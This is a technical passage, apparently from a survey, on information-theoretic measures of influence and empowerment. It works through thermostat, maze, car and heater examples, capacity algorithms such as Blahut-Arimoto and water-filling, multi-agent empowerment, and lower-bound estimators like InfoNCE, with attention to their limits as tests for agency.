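The uncertainty about the next reading is $h(0.1)$, or 0.469 bits, if we know the heater's setting, and at most 1 bit if we don't. The capacity from heater to reading is therefore $1-h(0.1)$, or 0.531 bits per step, whatever the value of $e$.

For realised influence we use directed information, which asks how much the setting reduces our uncertainty about the next reading once we know the earlier readings. After a cold reading, we expect a warm one. We will be wrong if the thermostat flips its decision and the room obeys, or if the thermostat decides correctly and the room disobeys. The probability of this is $0.9e+0.1(1-e)$, which simplifies to $0.1+0.8e$. Once we also know the setting, the probability of being wrong is only 0.1. The realised influence per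 step is therefore

$$h(0.1+0.8e)-h(0.1)$$

When $e$ is 0.1, this is $h(0.18)-h(0.1)$, or 0.211 bits. When $e$ is 0.01 it is about 0.025 bits, and when $e$ is 0 it is zero. So this measure counts the faulty thermostat, but not the reliable one, as influencing the room. A thermostat that ignores the temperature and tosses a coin ($e=0.5$) scores highest, with a realised influence equal to the full capacity of 0.531 bits.

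The faulty thermostat gets the same 0.21 bits as the two repeaters, because it and the room also pass a bit back and forth with 10% errors. Janzing and colleagues use such a pair as a counterexample to directed information. They argue that one side's influence on the other should be 0.531 bits at this error rate and approach 1 bit as the copying becomes perfect. Directed information approaches zero instead.

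The reliable thermostat's settings share 0.469 bits per step with the readings, but directed information counts all of it as the room's influence on the thermostat. More generally, according to *Directed Information* (2026), the average gap between observing the inputs and setting them by intervention equals the information flowing from outputs back to inputs.

This way of counting has some merit, because a perfectly reliable thermostat adds nothing of its own and can be thought of as a wire through which the room's past temperature affects its future temperature. But the same reasoning applies to every deterministic controller. Abel and colleagues prove that a deterministic environment gives an agent zero plasticity. Their mirror result lets us swap agent and environment, so a deterministic agent has zero realised empowerment. A chess program that always gives the same reply to the same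 moves would then have no influence on its opponent, even if it won every game. If their criterion for agency uses realised influence, no deterministic system can be an agent, and a thermostat could qualify only if a fault made its responses partly random.

People would usually pass, but partly only because nobody can record everything that affects a person's decisions, so some uncertainty about them always remains. Someone whose choices we could predict perfectly from what they had seen would score zero, while someone erratic would score well.

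### What the system knows about its own options

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston and Constant, make two distinctions in *Active Inference* (2026). *Objective* empowerment uses the real effects of actions, while *subjective* empowerment uses the effects the system expects. *Potential* empowerment covers every way the system could choose its actions, while *actual* empowerment covers only the choices its goals leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. When the player is in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option, so actual empowerment is lower.

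Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment in the T-shaped maze mentioned earlier. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and each arrangement is equally likely. The simulated animal can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It cannot leave an arm once it has entered, so it keeps getting whatever it found there.

At the start, subjective potential empowerment is 1 bit. Left and right both give an even chance of cheese or shock, so only two of the three actions can be told apart by their results. In a trap, every action has the same result and empowerment is 0. After a visit to the cue, one arm leads to cheese, the other leads to a shock, and staying shows the cue again, so empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits.

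Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, and they treat the three values as low, intermediate and high agency. But this holds only for potential empowerment. An animal that loves cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 throughout. By that measure, it has no more agency than a trapped animal, even though it solves the maze perfectly.

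They say they would ideally measure "true" empowerment, meaning what the agent can in fact do given its possibly mistaken beliefs and the limits its goals place on its choices. They acknowledge that they have no operational definition of it. They use the subjective potential version because they can compute it and because they intend their claim about exploration to be general.

They also set the animal's beliefs about the maze to the true probabilities, so that objective and subjective empowerment coincide. This is correct for a maze whose arrangement is still undecided. But in any particular maze, the cheese is already in one of the arms, and an observer who could see it would calculate an empowerment of 1.585 bits from the start. The cue changes what the animal knows, and therefore which results it can choose, but not what each action would do.

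A door with a four-digit lock shows how large this difference can be. A person who knows the code can open the door or leave it shut, which is 1 bit of empowerment. A person who doesn't know the code can press the same keys, but every code has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so their empowerment over the door is zero. In a milder example from Capdepuy, a walker at one end of a line of three cells has 1 bit of empowerment if it knows which end it is at, and 0.58 bits if it doesn't.

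A program that looks for agents from outside could most easily calculate the objective version, which would count both people at the door as able to open it. The subjective version is closer to what we mean by control, but we can calculate it only for a system whose beliefs we can read, and it's unclear what a thermostat's beliefs about heating would be. A person who is convinced that a disconnected button works would also have subjective empowerment, even though pressing the button does nothing.

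The maze results also depend on what counts as an observation. The standard software version of the maze records the animal's position, its reward and the cue separately, which makes 24 combinations. Each action then leads to a different set of combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the first step and visiting the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues therefore built a smaller maze with four observations. They also suggest measuring empowerment only over the observations that the agent has preferences about, here the reward. With the three actions above, this gives 1 bit before the cue and 1.585 bits after it, as in the small maze. But we must then know a system's preferences before we can measure its empowerment.

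### Limiting the controllers

Abel and colleagues let the investigator choose which controllers to maximise over. This allows a compromise between potential and realised influence, since we could include only the controllers that the system could run with its body, memory and computing power.

This excludes the idle car if doing nothing is the only rule it can follow without a driver. But the definition now needs a list of possible controllers, and it isn't obvious which ones belong on it. The car's receiver would carry out any sequence of commands, so someone could argue that the list should include every controller.

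The compromise also gives the reliable thermostat a score of zero. Suppose its dial allows three rules: always heat, never heat, or respond to the reading. All three are deterministic, so each has zero realised influence, and the maximum is also zero. The score rises only if we add controllers that choose at random, and the thermostat has no mechanism for doing that. An experimenter therefore has to supply the variation before a reliable system can be credited with influence.

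### Changing the decisions

One option is to override the system's decisions and see what happens. Capdepuy lists three ways of choosing the replacement actions. The experimenter can use every action equally often, use each action as often as the system normally does, or, as in empowerment, use whatever mixture gives the most information.

Janzing and colleagues use the system's normal frequencies. They imagine cutting the connection between cause and effect and feeding the open end with independent inputs that have the same frequencies as before. The influence is how much this changes the probabilities of what happens. The reliable thermostat has its heater on half the time, so the measure correctly gives it an influence of 0.531 bits on the room. The idle car scores zero because it always stays put, so the substituted inputs are the same as the original ones.

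Interventions can reveal influence that no recording would show. Capdepuy describes a circuit in which a random bit travels down two wires to a gate that outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. The inputs never differ, so the output is always 0. One wire can stand for a gust of wind, the other for a helmsman's correction, and an output of 1 for the ship being off course. In the record the ship is always on course, so the corrections seem to have no effect. If we set the corrections independently of the wind, the ship goes off course half the time, and once the wind is known, each correction has one full bit of influence on whether the ship is on course.

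To use this method, we need to know the causal structure already or be able to experiment. Observation alone is not enough. Janzing and colleagues point out that when two systems copy each other perfectly, no amount of data can show whether they interact at all. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that an intervention disturbs the system and so may not show how information flows when nobody disturbs it. For example, Janzing and colleagues describe a vaccine that elderly people ask for more often and that fails more often in them. Cutting the link means giving out the same number of doses at random, so the result describes a hypothetical population.

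The method's main weakness for finding agents is that it replaces the system's own way of choosing actions, which is what we wanted to test. A thermostat that tosses a coin also has its heater on half the time, so it gets the same 0.531 bits as the reliable one.

### Changing the goal

The experimenter can instead leave the decisions to the system and change what it is trying to achieve. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, measure how much the course of events reveals about which goal a person was pursuing. If $G$ is the goal, $A$ the sequence of actions and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows, then

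$$I(A\to\xi)=I(G;\xi)+I(A\to\xi\mid G)$$

The left side is realised influence when the goal varies. The first term on the right, called goal revelation, is the part of this influence that depends on the goal. The second is the part that remains when we know the goal, and it comes from randomness in how the person pursues it. If the person pursues the goal deterministically, the second term is zero and all of the realised influence is goal revelation.

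To apply this to the thermostat, we instruct it before each step to make the room either warm or cold, with equal probability. The reliable thermostat now has 0.531 bits of realised influence, all of it due to the instruction. The faulty one has the same total, but only 0.320 bits depend on the instruction. The remaining 0.211 bits, which we credited to it as influence earlier, come entirely from its errors. The table compares four controllers in the same room, in bits per step.

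| Controller | Potential influence | Realised influence on its usual task | Decisions replaced at their usual frequencies | Goal revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable thermostat | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Thermostat with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Coin toss | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Heater always off | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column puts the controllers in a sensible order. The values in that column also needn't be far below capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and treated each outcome as a possible goal. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, and the best pursuit of the goals revealed 0.497 bits, or 85% of that capacity.

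The drawback is that the definition again depends on goals. Someone has to list them and assign each a probability, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a different list gives different numbers. Their measure also does not depend on whether the system achieves the goal. If someone crosses the thermostat's wires so that it cools the room when told to warm it, the instruction is as easy to infer from the result as before, so the score is still 0.531 bits.

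We also have to decide what counts as giving a system a goal. Turning a thermostat's dial seems to qualify, but then so might setting a clock, which can affect which trains people catch. For the toy car and the person in the chair, the result depends on how we deliver the instructions, because the person can follow speech but not radio signals, and the car can follow only radio signals.

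## Computing channel capacity when the dynamics are known

Potential influence is a maximum over every way of choosing the actions, so calculating it means finding the best mix of actions. If we know the dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome after each action, a short program can find the capacity of a small system as accurately as we like. Large systems need shortcuts and continuous ones need an assumption about noise, either of which can change the result.

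### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard method in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best mix of actions, usually every action equally often, and improves the guess in rounds of three steps each.

1. Work out how often each outcome $s$ would occur under the current mix $p(a)$. Call this $q(s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s\mid a)$.
2. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that average: $d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)}$.
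3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Actions with distinctive outcomes therefore become more common, and redundant ones become rarer.

For example, suppose a heater is off and its on/off button works with probability 1/2. If we are equally likely to press the button once or leave it alone, the heater ends up on 25% of the time. Leaving the button alone scores $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 0.415 bits, and pressing it scores 0.208 bits. Step 3 then lowers the probability of pressing from 50% to 46.4%.

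| Round | Probability of pressing | Score for leaving it | Score for pressing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

We can use the scores to decide when to stop. Their average under the current mix is the mutual information, which can't exceed the capacity $C$. The largest score can't be below the capacity. To see why, let $p^*$ be the best mix and $q^*$ the outcome probabilities it produces. Then

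$$\max_a d(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a p^*(a)\,d(a)\;=\;C+\sum_s q^*(s)\log_2\frac{q^*(s)}{q(s)}\;\ge\;C$$

because the last sum is never negative. After three rounds, we know that the heater's capacity is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. By the sixth round the gap is below 0.01 bits. At the optimum, as Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, explain, every action in the mix has a score equal to the capacity, and no unused action scores higher.

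Programs often use a weaker rule and stop when the estimate barely changes from one round to the next. Jung and colleagues stopped when the change fell below 0.00001, or after 150 rounds. A small change usually means the estimate is close to the capacity, but only a small gap between the two limits guarantees it.

No such guarantee exists for the mix itself. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2022) proves that no algorithm can find the best mix, or even be guaranteed to get close to it, for every channel with three or more inputs. In the paper's example, two of three actions have the same effect, so any split between them is equally good. If one of the two becomes very slightly less reliable, the best mix excludes it, so a change in the channel too small to measure can move half the probability from one action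 to the other. This doesn't affect empowerment, which uses only the capacity, but it is another reason not to read the best mix as a description of what the system tends to do.

### How the cost grows with the horizon

When the horizon is longer than one step, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single input. With four actions there are 1,024 sequences at a horizon of 5, about a million at a horizon of 10, and about 1.1 trillion at a horizon of 20. Storing one probability for each sequence at a horizon of 20 would take nearly nine terabytes, and in every round the algorithm must do a calculation for each combination of sequence and outcome.

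The number of rounds is a much smaller problem than the number of sequences. With $m$ sequences, the classic limit on the rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ bits of the capacity is $(\log_2 m)/\varepsilon$. For an accuracy of 0.01 bits, the limit is 2,000 rounds at a horizon of 10 and 4,000 at a horizon of 20, so it doubles while the work in each round grows at least a millionfold. Fasoulakis and colleagues derive a much lower limit for any fixed accuracy, but this doesn't reduce the number of sequences.

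In a deterministic world, we can count the reachable states instead of listing every action sequence. A program finds the cells the walker can reach in one step, then the cells it can reach from those, and so on. In 20 steps the walker has about 95 trillion sequences of its five moves, but they end in only 841 different cells. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 841, or about 9.72 bits, which a laptop can compute almost instantly.

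This shortcut greatly overestimates capacity when outcomes are uncertain, because it counts every possible outcome as one the system can bring about. The heater has two possible states, so counting gives 1 bit instead of 0.322. If we disconnected the button and the heater came on at random, counting would still give 1 bit, although the true capacity would be zero. A program that identified agents this way would classify a leaf blowing in the wind as a powerful agent.

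Another shortcut is to prune the sequences. Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, which examines all the short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most, and extends only those by a few more steps. According to Jung and colleagues, this kind of pruning can lengthen the horizon more than tenfold in discrete worlds for a similar amount of computation. But the first few steps of a sequence may be a poor guide to its later effects. Reaching for a telephone changes little in the next three seconds but possibly a great deal in the next hour, so a program that prunes after three seconds may discard it.

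We could also test a random sample of sequences. A sample of 1,000 can't give an estimate above $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, even if the true capacity is higher. It can also miss rare sequences that matter. For the door with the four-digit lock, a sample of 1,000 codes has a 90% chance of leaving out the one that works, in which case the program finds no control over the door.

Pruning and sampling can underestimate the capacity but not overestimate it, since removing options can't raise a maximum. If the outcome probabilities are right, a positive result from a subset of sequences proves that the full capacity is positive. The full capacity may still be positive when the result is zero, because the omitted sequences could lead to different outcomes.

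### Noise sets the answer in continuous systems

A real toy car can stop anywhere on the floor, not just in one of 61 cells. If it could travel any exact distance and we could measure that distance exactly, its capacity would be infinite, because the digits of a single distance could encode any amount of information. Simulations with a fixed list of moves have a milder form of this problem. Nearly every sequence of moves ends in a slightly different state, so empowerment is roughly the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever the system starts.

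To get a useful value, we have to include noise. Suppose the driver chooses how far the car goes along a line, forwards or backwards, and the wheels slip by a random amount. Let $P$ be the limit on the average squared distance, which engineers call the power, and let $N$ be the variance of the slip. If the slip follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the capacity is

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

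When $P/N$ is 3, this is half of $\log_2 4$, or 1 bit. If we halve the standard deviation of the noise, its variance falls to a quarter and the ratio rises to 12. The capacity is then half of $\log_2 13$, or about 1.85 bits. Each further halving adds nearly another bit, without limit. Capacity would also grow without limit if we didn't limit the power, because the driver could then choose distances so far apart that the slip didn't matter.

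Slip is a property of the car, but the noise in a calculation often also includes measurement error, and sometimes the modeller invents the noise. Jung and colleagues added artificial noise to simulated machines whose movements were otherwise deterministic. They warn that if the noise is too small compared with the distance between outcomes, empowerment is always close to its maximum, and if it is too large, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart. They set the noise, the horizon and the length of each time step by trial and error, separately for each machine.

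Units matter for the same reason. Changing from metres to centimetres has no effect if we also convert the noise, because $P/N$ stays the same. But for a pendulum, Jung and colleagues gave the noise a variance of 0.01 in both the angle and the speed of rotation, which have different units. Measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians while keeping the variance at 0.01 would make the signal 57 times larger relative to the noise, which could increase the capacity by up to 5.8 bits.

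Instead of adding noise, we can round the outcomes to a finite resolution, but rounding creates its own errors. Salge and colleagues imagine something that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is zero. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit, even though the line and the mover are the same in both places.

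### Sampling the outcomes

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a sum over outcomes, which becomes an integral when the outcomes are continuous. Jung and colleagues approximate this integral with random samples. They list all the action sequences and use the model to find the distribution of outcomes after each one, for example a Gaussian with a known mean and spread. They then draw $K$ sample outcomes $s_{a,1},\dots,s_{a,K}$ for each sequence $a$ and replace its score with

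$$d(a)\approx\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{p(s_{a,j}\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s_{a,j}\mid a')}$$

Each term compares a sampled outcome's probability after the sequence that produced it with its average probability across sequences. If many other sequences could easily have produced the same outcome, the term is small. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

Each round compares every sample with every sequence, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. For the pendulum, with five actions, three steps and 200 samples per sequence, a round needs about 3 million comparisons. A fourth step would multiply this by 25. To look further ahead without adding steps, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several ticks of the simulation, which excludes any plan that switches actions sooner.

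Sampling also adds random error. In one test, a program steered a simulated bicycle by always choosing the action that led to the highest empowerment. The bicycle started upright but already tipping sideways. It recovered when tipping one way but fell when tipping equally fast the other way, although the two situations are mirror images. With more samples, it recovered from both.

### The linear approximation

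A faster method replaces the dynamics with a linear formula, $S=TA+Z$. Here $A$ is the list of actions, $S$ the outcome and $Z$ Gaussian noise, and the matrix $T$ says how much each part of the outcome changes when we change each action a little. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the system into channels that don't interfere with each other. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the capacity is

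$$C=\max_{P_1+P_2+\cdots\le P}\;\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2P_i\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of channel $i$ and $P_i$ is its share of the power. (The formula printed by Salge and colleagues has $\sigma_i$ where it should have $\sigma_i^2$.)

The best way to divide the power among the channels is called *water-filling*. Power goes first to the strongest channel, until a little more would add just as much capacity in the next strongest. After that, both receive power, and so on. Take two channels with $\sigma^2$ equal to 4 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger channel and give 1 bit. With 2.75 units in total, the stronger channel gets 1.75 and the weaker gets 1, which gives 2 bits.

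Water-filling has a surprising consequence for comparisons. Suppose one car runs on a rail and moves 4 cm per unit of command, while another can move in two directions, but only 2 cm per unit in each. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm in every direction.

| Power limit | Car on a rail | Car with two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 15 | 3.96 bits | 4.95 bits |

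Which car has more control therefore depends on the power limit. Salge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between positions of a single pendulum. When they raised the power limit, a new peak in empowerment appeared around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and a program that sought high empowerment left it hanging there instead of swinging it up. They also point out that a total power limit suits radio transmitters better than robots, whose motors usually have fixed upper and lower limits.

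The linear formula is accurate only if the effects of actions are roughly proportional to their size. A doorbell that rings only when pressed firmly has a slope of zero at rest, so the method calculates that a person has no control over it. The method can also overestimate control near a wall. It may treat a car 1 cm from the wall as free to drive a metre towards it, when every drive longer than 1 cm ends at the wall. Salge and colleagues note that the method softens sudden changes, such as the moment when a box comes within reach, which exact empowerment is particularly good at detecting. Longer time steps make the approximation worse.

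### Actions that respond to observations

The push-button heater also shows why fixing the actions in advance can be misleading. Each press has an even chance of flipping the heater, so after any fixed sequence with one or more presses, it is on with probability 1/2. Open-loop capacity therefore stays at 0.322 bits however long the horizon. Someone who can see the heater can press until it comes on and then stop, which fails only if no press flips it. Closed-loop capacity from the button to the heater's final state therefore rises from 0.56 bits over two steps to 0.90 over five and 0.99 over ten.

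Closed-loop capacity is harder to compute because the inputs are plans that specify what to do after each observation. With four actions and two possible observations per step, a five-step plan has to cover 31 situations. There are $4^{31}$ such plans, or nearly five billion billion, compared with 1,024 open-loop sequences. Versions of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for directed information avoid listing the plans, but they still process every possible history of actions and observations, and the number of histories also grows exponentially.

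Boche and colleagues note that for some channels with memory, no algorithm can compute the capacity. Those results concern channels used indefinitely, so a fixed horizon avoids this problem, but it does not avoid the exponential growth. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be true of a walker on a reliable grid, but the heater example suggests it is false where actions often fail and the system can detect the failures, as in much of what people do.

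### When several agents act at once

With more than one agent, each agent's channel depends on what the others do. Suppose two people have remote controls for the same car, their commands add together, and each has the power ratio of 3 that gave 1 bit. If the second person does nothing, the first person's capacity is still 1 bit. If the second person drives at random with full power, those movements are noise to the first, whose capacity falls to $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\tfrac34)$, or 0.40 bits. So although a system's empowerment doesn't depend on what its own controller does, we have to specify what the other agents' controllers do to compute it.

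Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the group as an *interference channel*, a model from communications engineering in which several transmitters disturb each other's signals. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the others' actions are noise. Using the linear approximation, they calculate the total noise for agent $n$ as

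$$\Sigma_n=N_n+\sum_{m\neq n}T_{nm}K_mT_{nm}^{\top}$$

Here $N_n$ is the noise in agent $n$'s sensor, $T_{nm}$ is the effect of agent $m$'s actions on what agent $n$ observes, and $K_m$ describes how much $m$'s actions vary. The program uses water-filling to find the best mix for one agent while keeping the others' mixes fixed, then does the same for each other agent in turn, and repeats until no mix changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could increase its own empowerment by changing only its own mix. Under certain conditions the procedure always reaches the same equilibrium.

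The equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the example with two remote controls, both people use full power and have 0.40 bits each, although either would have 1 bit if the other stopped.

Shah and colleagues then let agents act to increase their own empowerment, starting with two motorised pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other back. When the motors were similar, both could reach the top, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. If the right-hand pendulum instead acted to increase the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one could get upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak.

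They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. On its own, this tendency soon made the flock move in one direction, and average empowerment over heading fell steadily as the agents aligned. When each agent steered to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. An agent's empowerment can therefore fall because its neighbours have lined up, even if its body and steering stay the same.

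These experiments show how empowerment works as a drive, but the method is circular as a way of finding agents, because we have to list the players before we can calculate the equilibrium. If we include the idle toy car as a player, its possible movements count as noise for everyone it could bump into, even though nobody is driving it. If we leave it out, we have already decided that it isn't an agent.

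### Which comparisons remain meaningful

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* recommends comparing systems only when the boundary, resolution or noise, horizon and method of counting energy use are the same, and reporting each of these choices. It also suggests calculating empowerment over a range of energy budgets instead of giving a single number. For the two cars above, the resulting curve would show the crossover, which a measurement at one power limit would miss.

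A horizon that is too short or too long can hide differences in empowerment between positions. Over one step, a walker in the middle of a closed room three cells wide has the same 2.32 bits as a walker on an open plain. Over five steps, the walker in the room has 3.17 bits and the walker on the plain has 5.93. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of 100 connected cells, a walker with 100 steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100$ in every position.

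The safest comparisons are between two states of one system, such as a car before and after a wheel comes off, with everything else in the calculation fixed. Comparing different systems is reasonable if they affect the same output and we measure it with the same noise, though we should check that the ranking holds over a sensible range of power limits and horizons. We can't rank the toy car against the thermostat this way, because we have no common scale for converting centimetres of error into degrees of temperature.

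Whether capacity is zero or positive depends less on the noise, units and horizon than its exact value does. The stone's capacity is zero for any choice of the three. In the Gaussian formula, the capacity of a car that can move is positive for any finite amount of noise. A computed zero needs checking, because rounding, pruning or a flat slope may have produced it. More accurate computation won't remove the false positive for the idle car, because its true capacity is above zero.

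## Estimating empowerment from recorded behaviour

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every action. For a person at work or a program browsing the web, we usually have only a log of what the system observed, what it did and what happened next. The log covers only the actions the system took, but capacity depends on the best way of choosing among all the actions it could have taken. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, point out that empowerment is therefore a property of the state a system is in and doesn't depend on what the system does there.

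Every entry in an hour's log of the idle toy car records no command and no movement. The log would look the same if the motor had burnt out.

The simplest way to use a log is to count how often each outcome followed each action, treat the fractions as probabilities and run the algorithm on them. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) replaces the counts with a trained model of the dynamics. Counting overstates control when data are scarce. Suppose a lamp glows red or green at random, whichever of two buttons we press. If we press each button once, the colours differ half the time, and we then estimate 1 bit, as if the buttons controlled the lamp perfectly. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true capacity is zero. On the web, the same text rarely appears twice, so almost every action would seem to have its own result.

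Like the barometer's needle, an action in a log can predict an outcome without affecting it when an unrecorded factor causes both. More data of the same kind won't correct this.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid modelling the dynamics by training a program to guess which action was taken, given the situation before and after it. If the guesses are good, the actions must have made a difference.

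To turn this into a measurement, we write the mutual information between action $A$ and later state $S'$, starting from state $s$, as a difference:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$$

$H(A\mid s)$ is our uncertainty about the action beforehand, in bits, and $H(A\mid S',s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the result. We can calculate the first term from the mix of actions. The other depends on $p(a\mid s',s)$, the true probability of each action given the result, which we don't know. We replace it with the program's guess, $q(a\mid s',s)$. On average, no guess can score better than the true probabilities:

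$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(A\mid S',s)]=-H(A\mid S',s)$$

This holds because the gap between the two sides is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. Substituting the guess therefore gives a lower bound, which Mohamed and Rezende credit to David Barber and Felix Agakov:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)]$$

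The dynamics now affect only which results we average over, so we can act, record what happens and average the scores without specifying any transition probabilities.

Take the panel whose lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, with both buttons pressed equally often. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The bound depends on how confident the program is that the colour matches the button:

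| Program's confidence | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | −0.33 |

Only the correct confidence, 90%, gives the true value. An overconfident program can produce a negative estimate, because its wrong predictions lower the estimate so much.

To estimate capacity instead of the information in one particular mix of actions, Mohamed and Rezende alternate between two steps. They train the guessing program on recent experience, then shift the mix towards actions it can recognise from their results. The computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. They tested the method in simulated rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also calculate exact values with Blahut-Arimoto. The program worked from images of 20 by 20 pixels with a horizon of five steps. In a world of two rooms, its estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with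 the exact values but an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that they followed the right pattern but were slightly off in size.

They then tried worlds with movable objects, where the number of states quickly becomes too large for the exact method. In one, a key opened a door between two rooms. Estimated empowerment was highest near the key until the simulated agent picked it up, and then highest near the door.

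*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two ways in which such an estimate falls short of capacity:

$$\text{bound from guesses}\;\le\;\text{information under the actual policy}\;\le\;\text{capacity}$$

Better guesses close the gap on the left, but the gap on the right closes only if the policy happens to use the best mix of actions. Mohamed and Rezende could change the mix because their program chose the actions, whereas the mix in a finished log is fixed. For the idle car, $H(A\mid s)$ is zero, so even perfect guesses give a bound of zero.

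### Picking the real outcome out of a line-up

It is hard to assign a probability to every possible action when actions are sentences or web browser commands. Contrastive estimators avoid this because they only need a score for how well an action matches an outcome. We mix the real outcome with $K-1$ others from elsewhere in the log, and train a scoring function, the *critic*, to pick out the real one.

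*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the most widely used version, InfoNCE. If $x$ is the action, $y_1$ the real outcome, $y_2,\dots,y_K$ the decoys and $f$ the critic's score, which is always positive, then

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{f(x,y_1)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}f(x,y_j)}\right]$$

If the critic gives every outcome the same score, the fraction is 1 and the bound is zero. If the real outcome gets nearly all of the total score, the fraction approaches $K$. It can't exceed $K$, because $f(x,y_1)$ is one of the terms in the sum. The estimate therefore can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, however strong the actual influence is.

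The critic has to find which place in the line-up holds the real outcome, and its only clue is the way outcomes depend on actions. It therefore can't extract more information about that place than the action and outcome share, so the result is a lower bound.

The estimate falls short well before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is $I$ bits, InfoNCE gives at most

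$$I-\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^{I}-1}{K}\right)$$

When the true value is 2 bits and the line-ups are of four, the ceiling is also 2 bits, but the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits. The walker on the open grid has a five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits, but the estimate can reach at most 4.98 bits with line-ups of 64 and 5.63 bits with line-ups of 256. For true values below 1 bit, the highest possible estimate with line-ups of 256 is less than 0.01 bits too low.

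Another problem, raised by Ryu and colleagues, is that training doesn't determine the absolute size of the critic's scores, because multiplying all the scores for one action by 1,000 leaves the fraction in the formula unchanged. Using the scores themselves to measure information can therefore give a biased answer. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding line-ups made entirely of decoys and training the critic to recognise those too.

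### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method turns $N$ samples into a number that, with 99% reliability, is no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution behind the data. Then for 50 samples or more, with a probability of at least 96%, the number it gives is no higher than

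$$2\ln N+5$$

in natural-logarithm units, each worth 1.44 bits. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and a million at most about 47. Certifying 100 bits would take over 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. If we draw 1,000 values at random from a pool of 50 million, there is only about a 1% chance that any value comes up twice, so the sample will almost always look like one from an infinite pool. But a variable with 50 million possible values can share at most 25.6 bits of information with another variable. A method that assumes nothing about the pool must therefore allow for the possibility that the shared information is no more than 25.6 bits.

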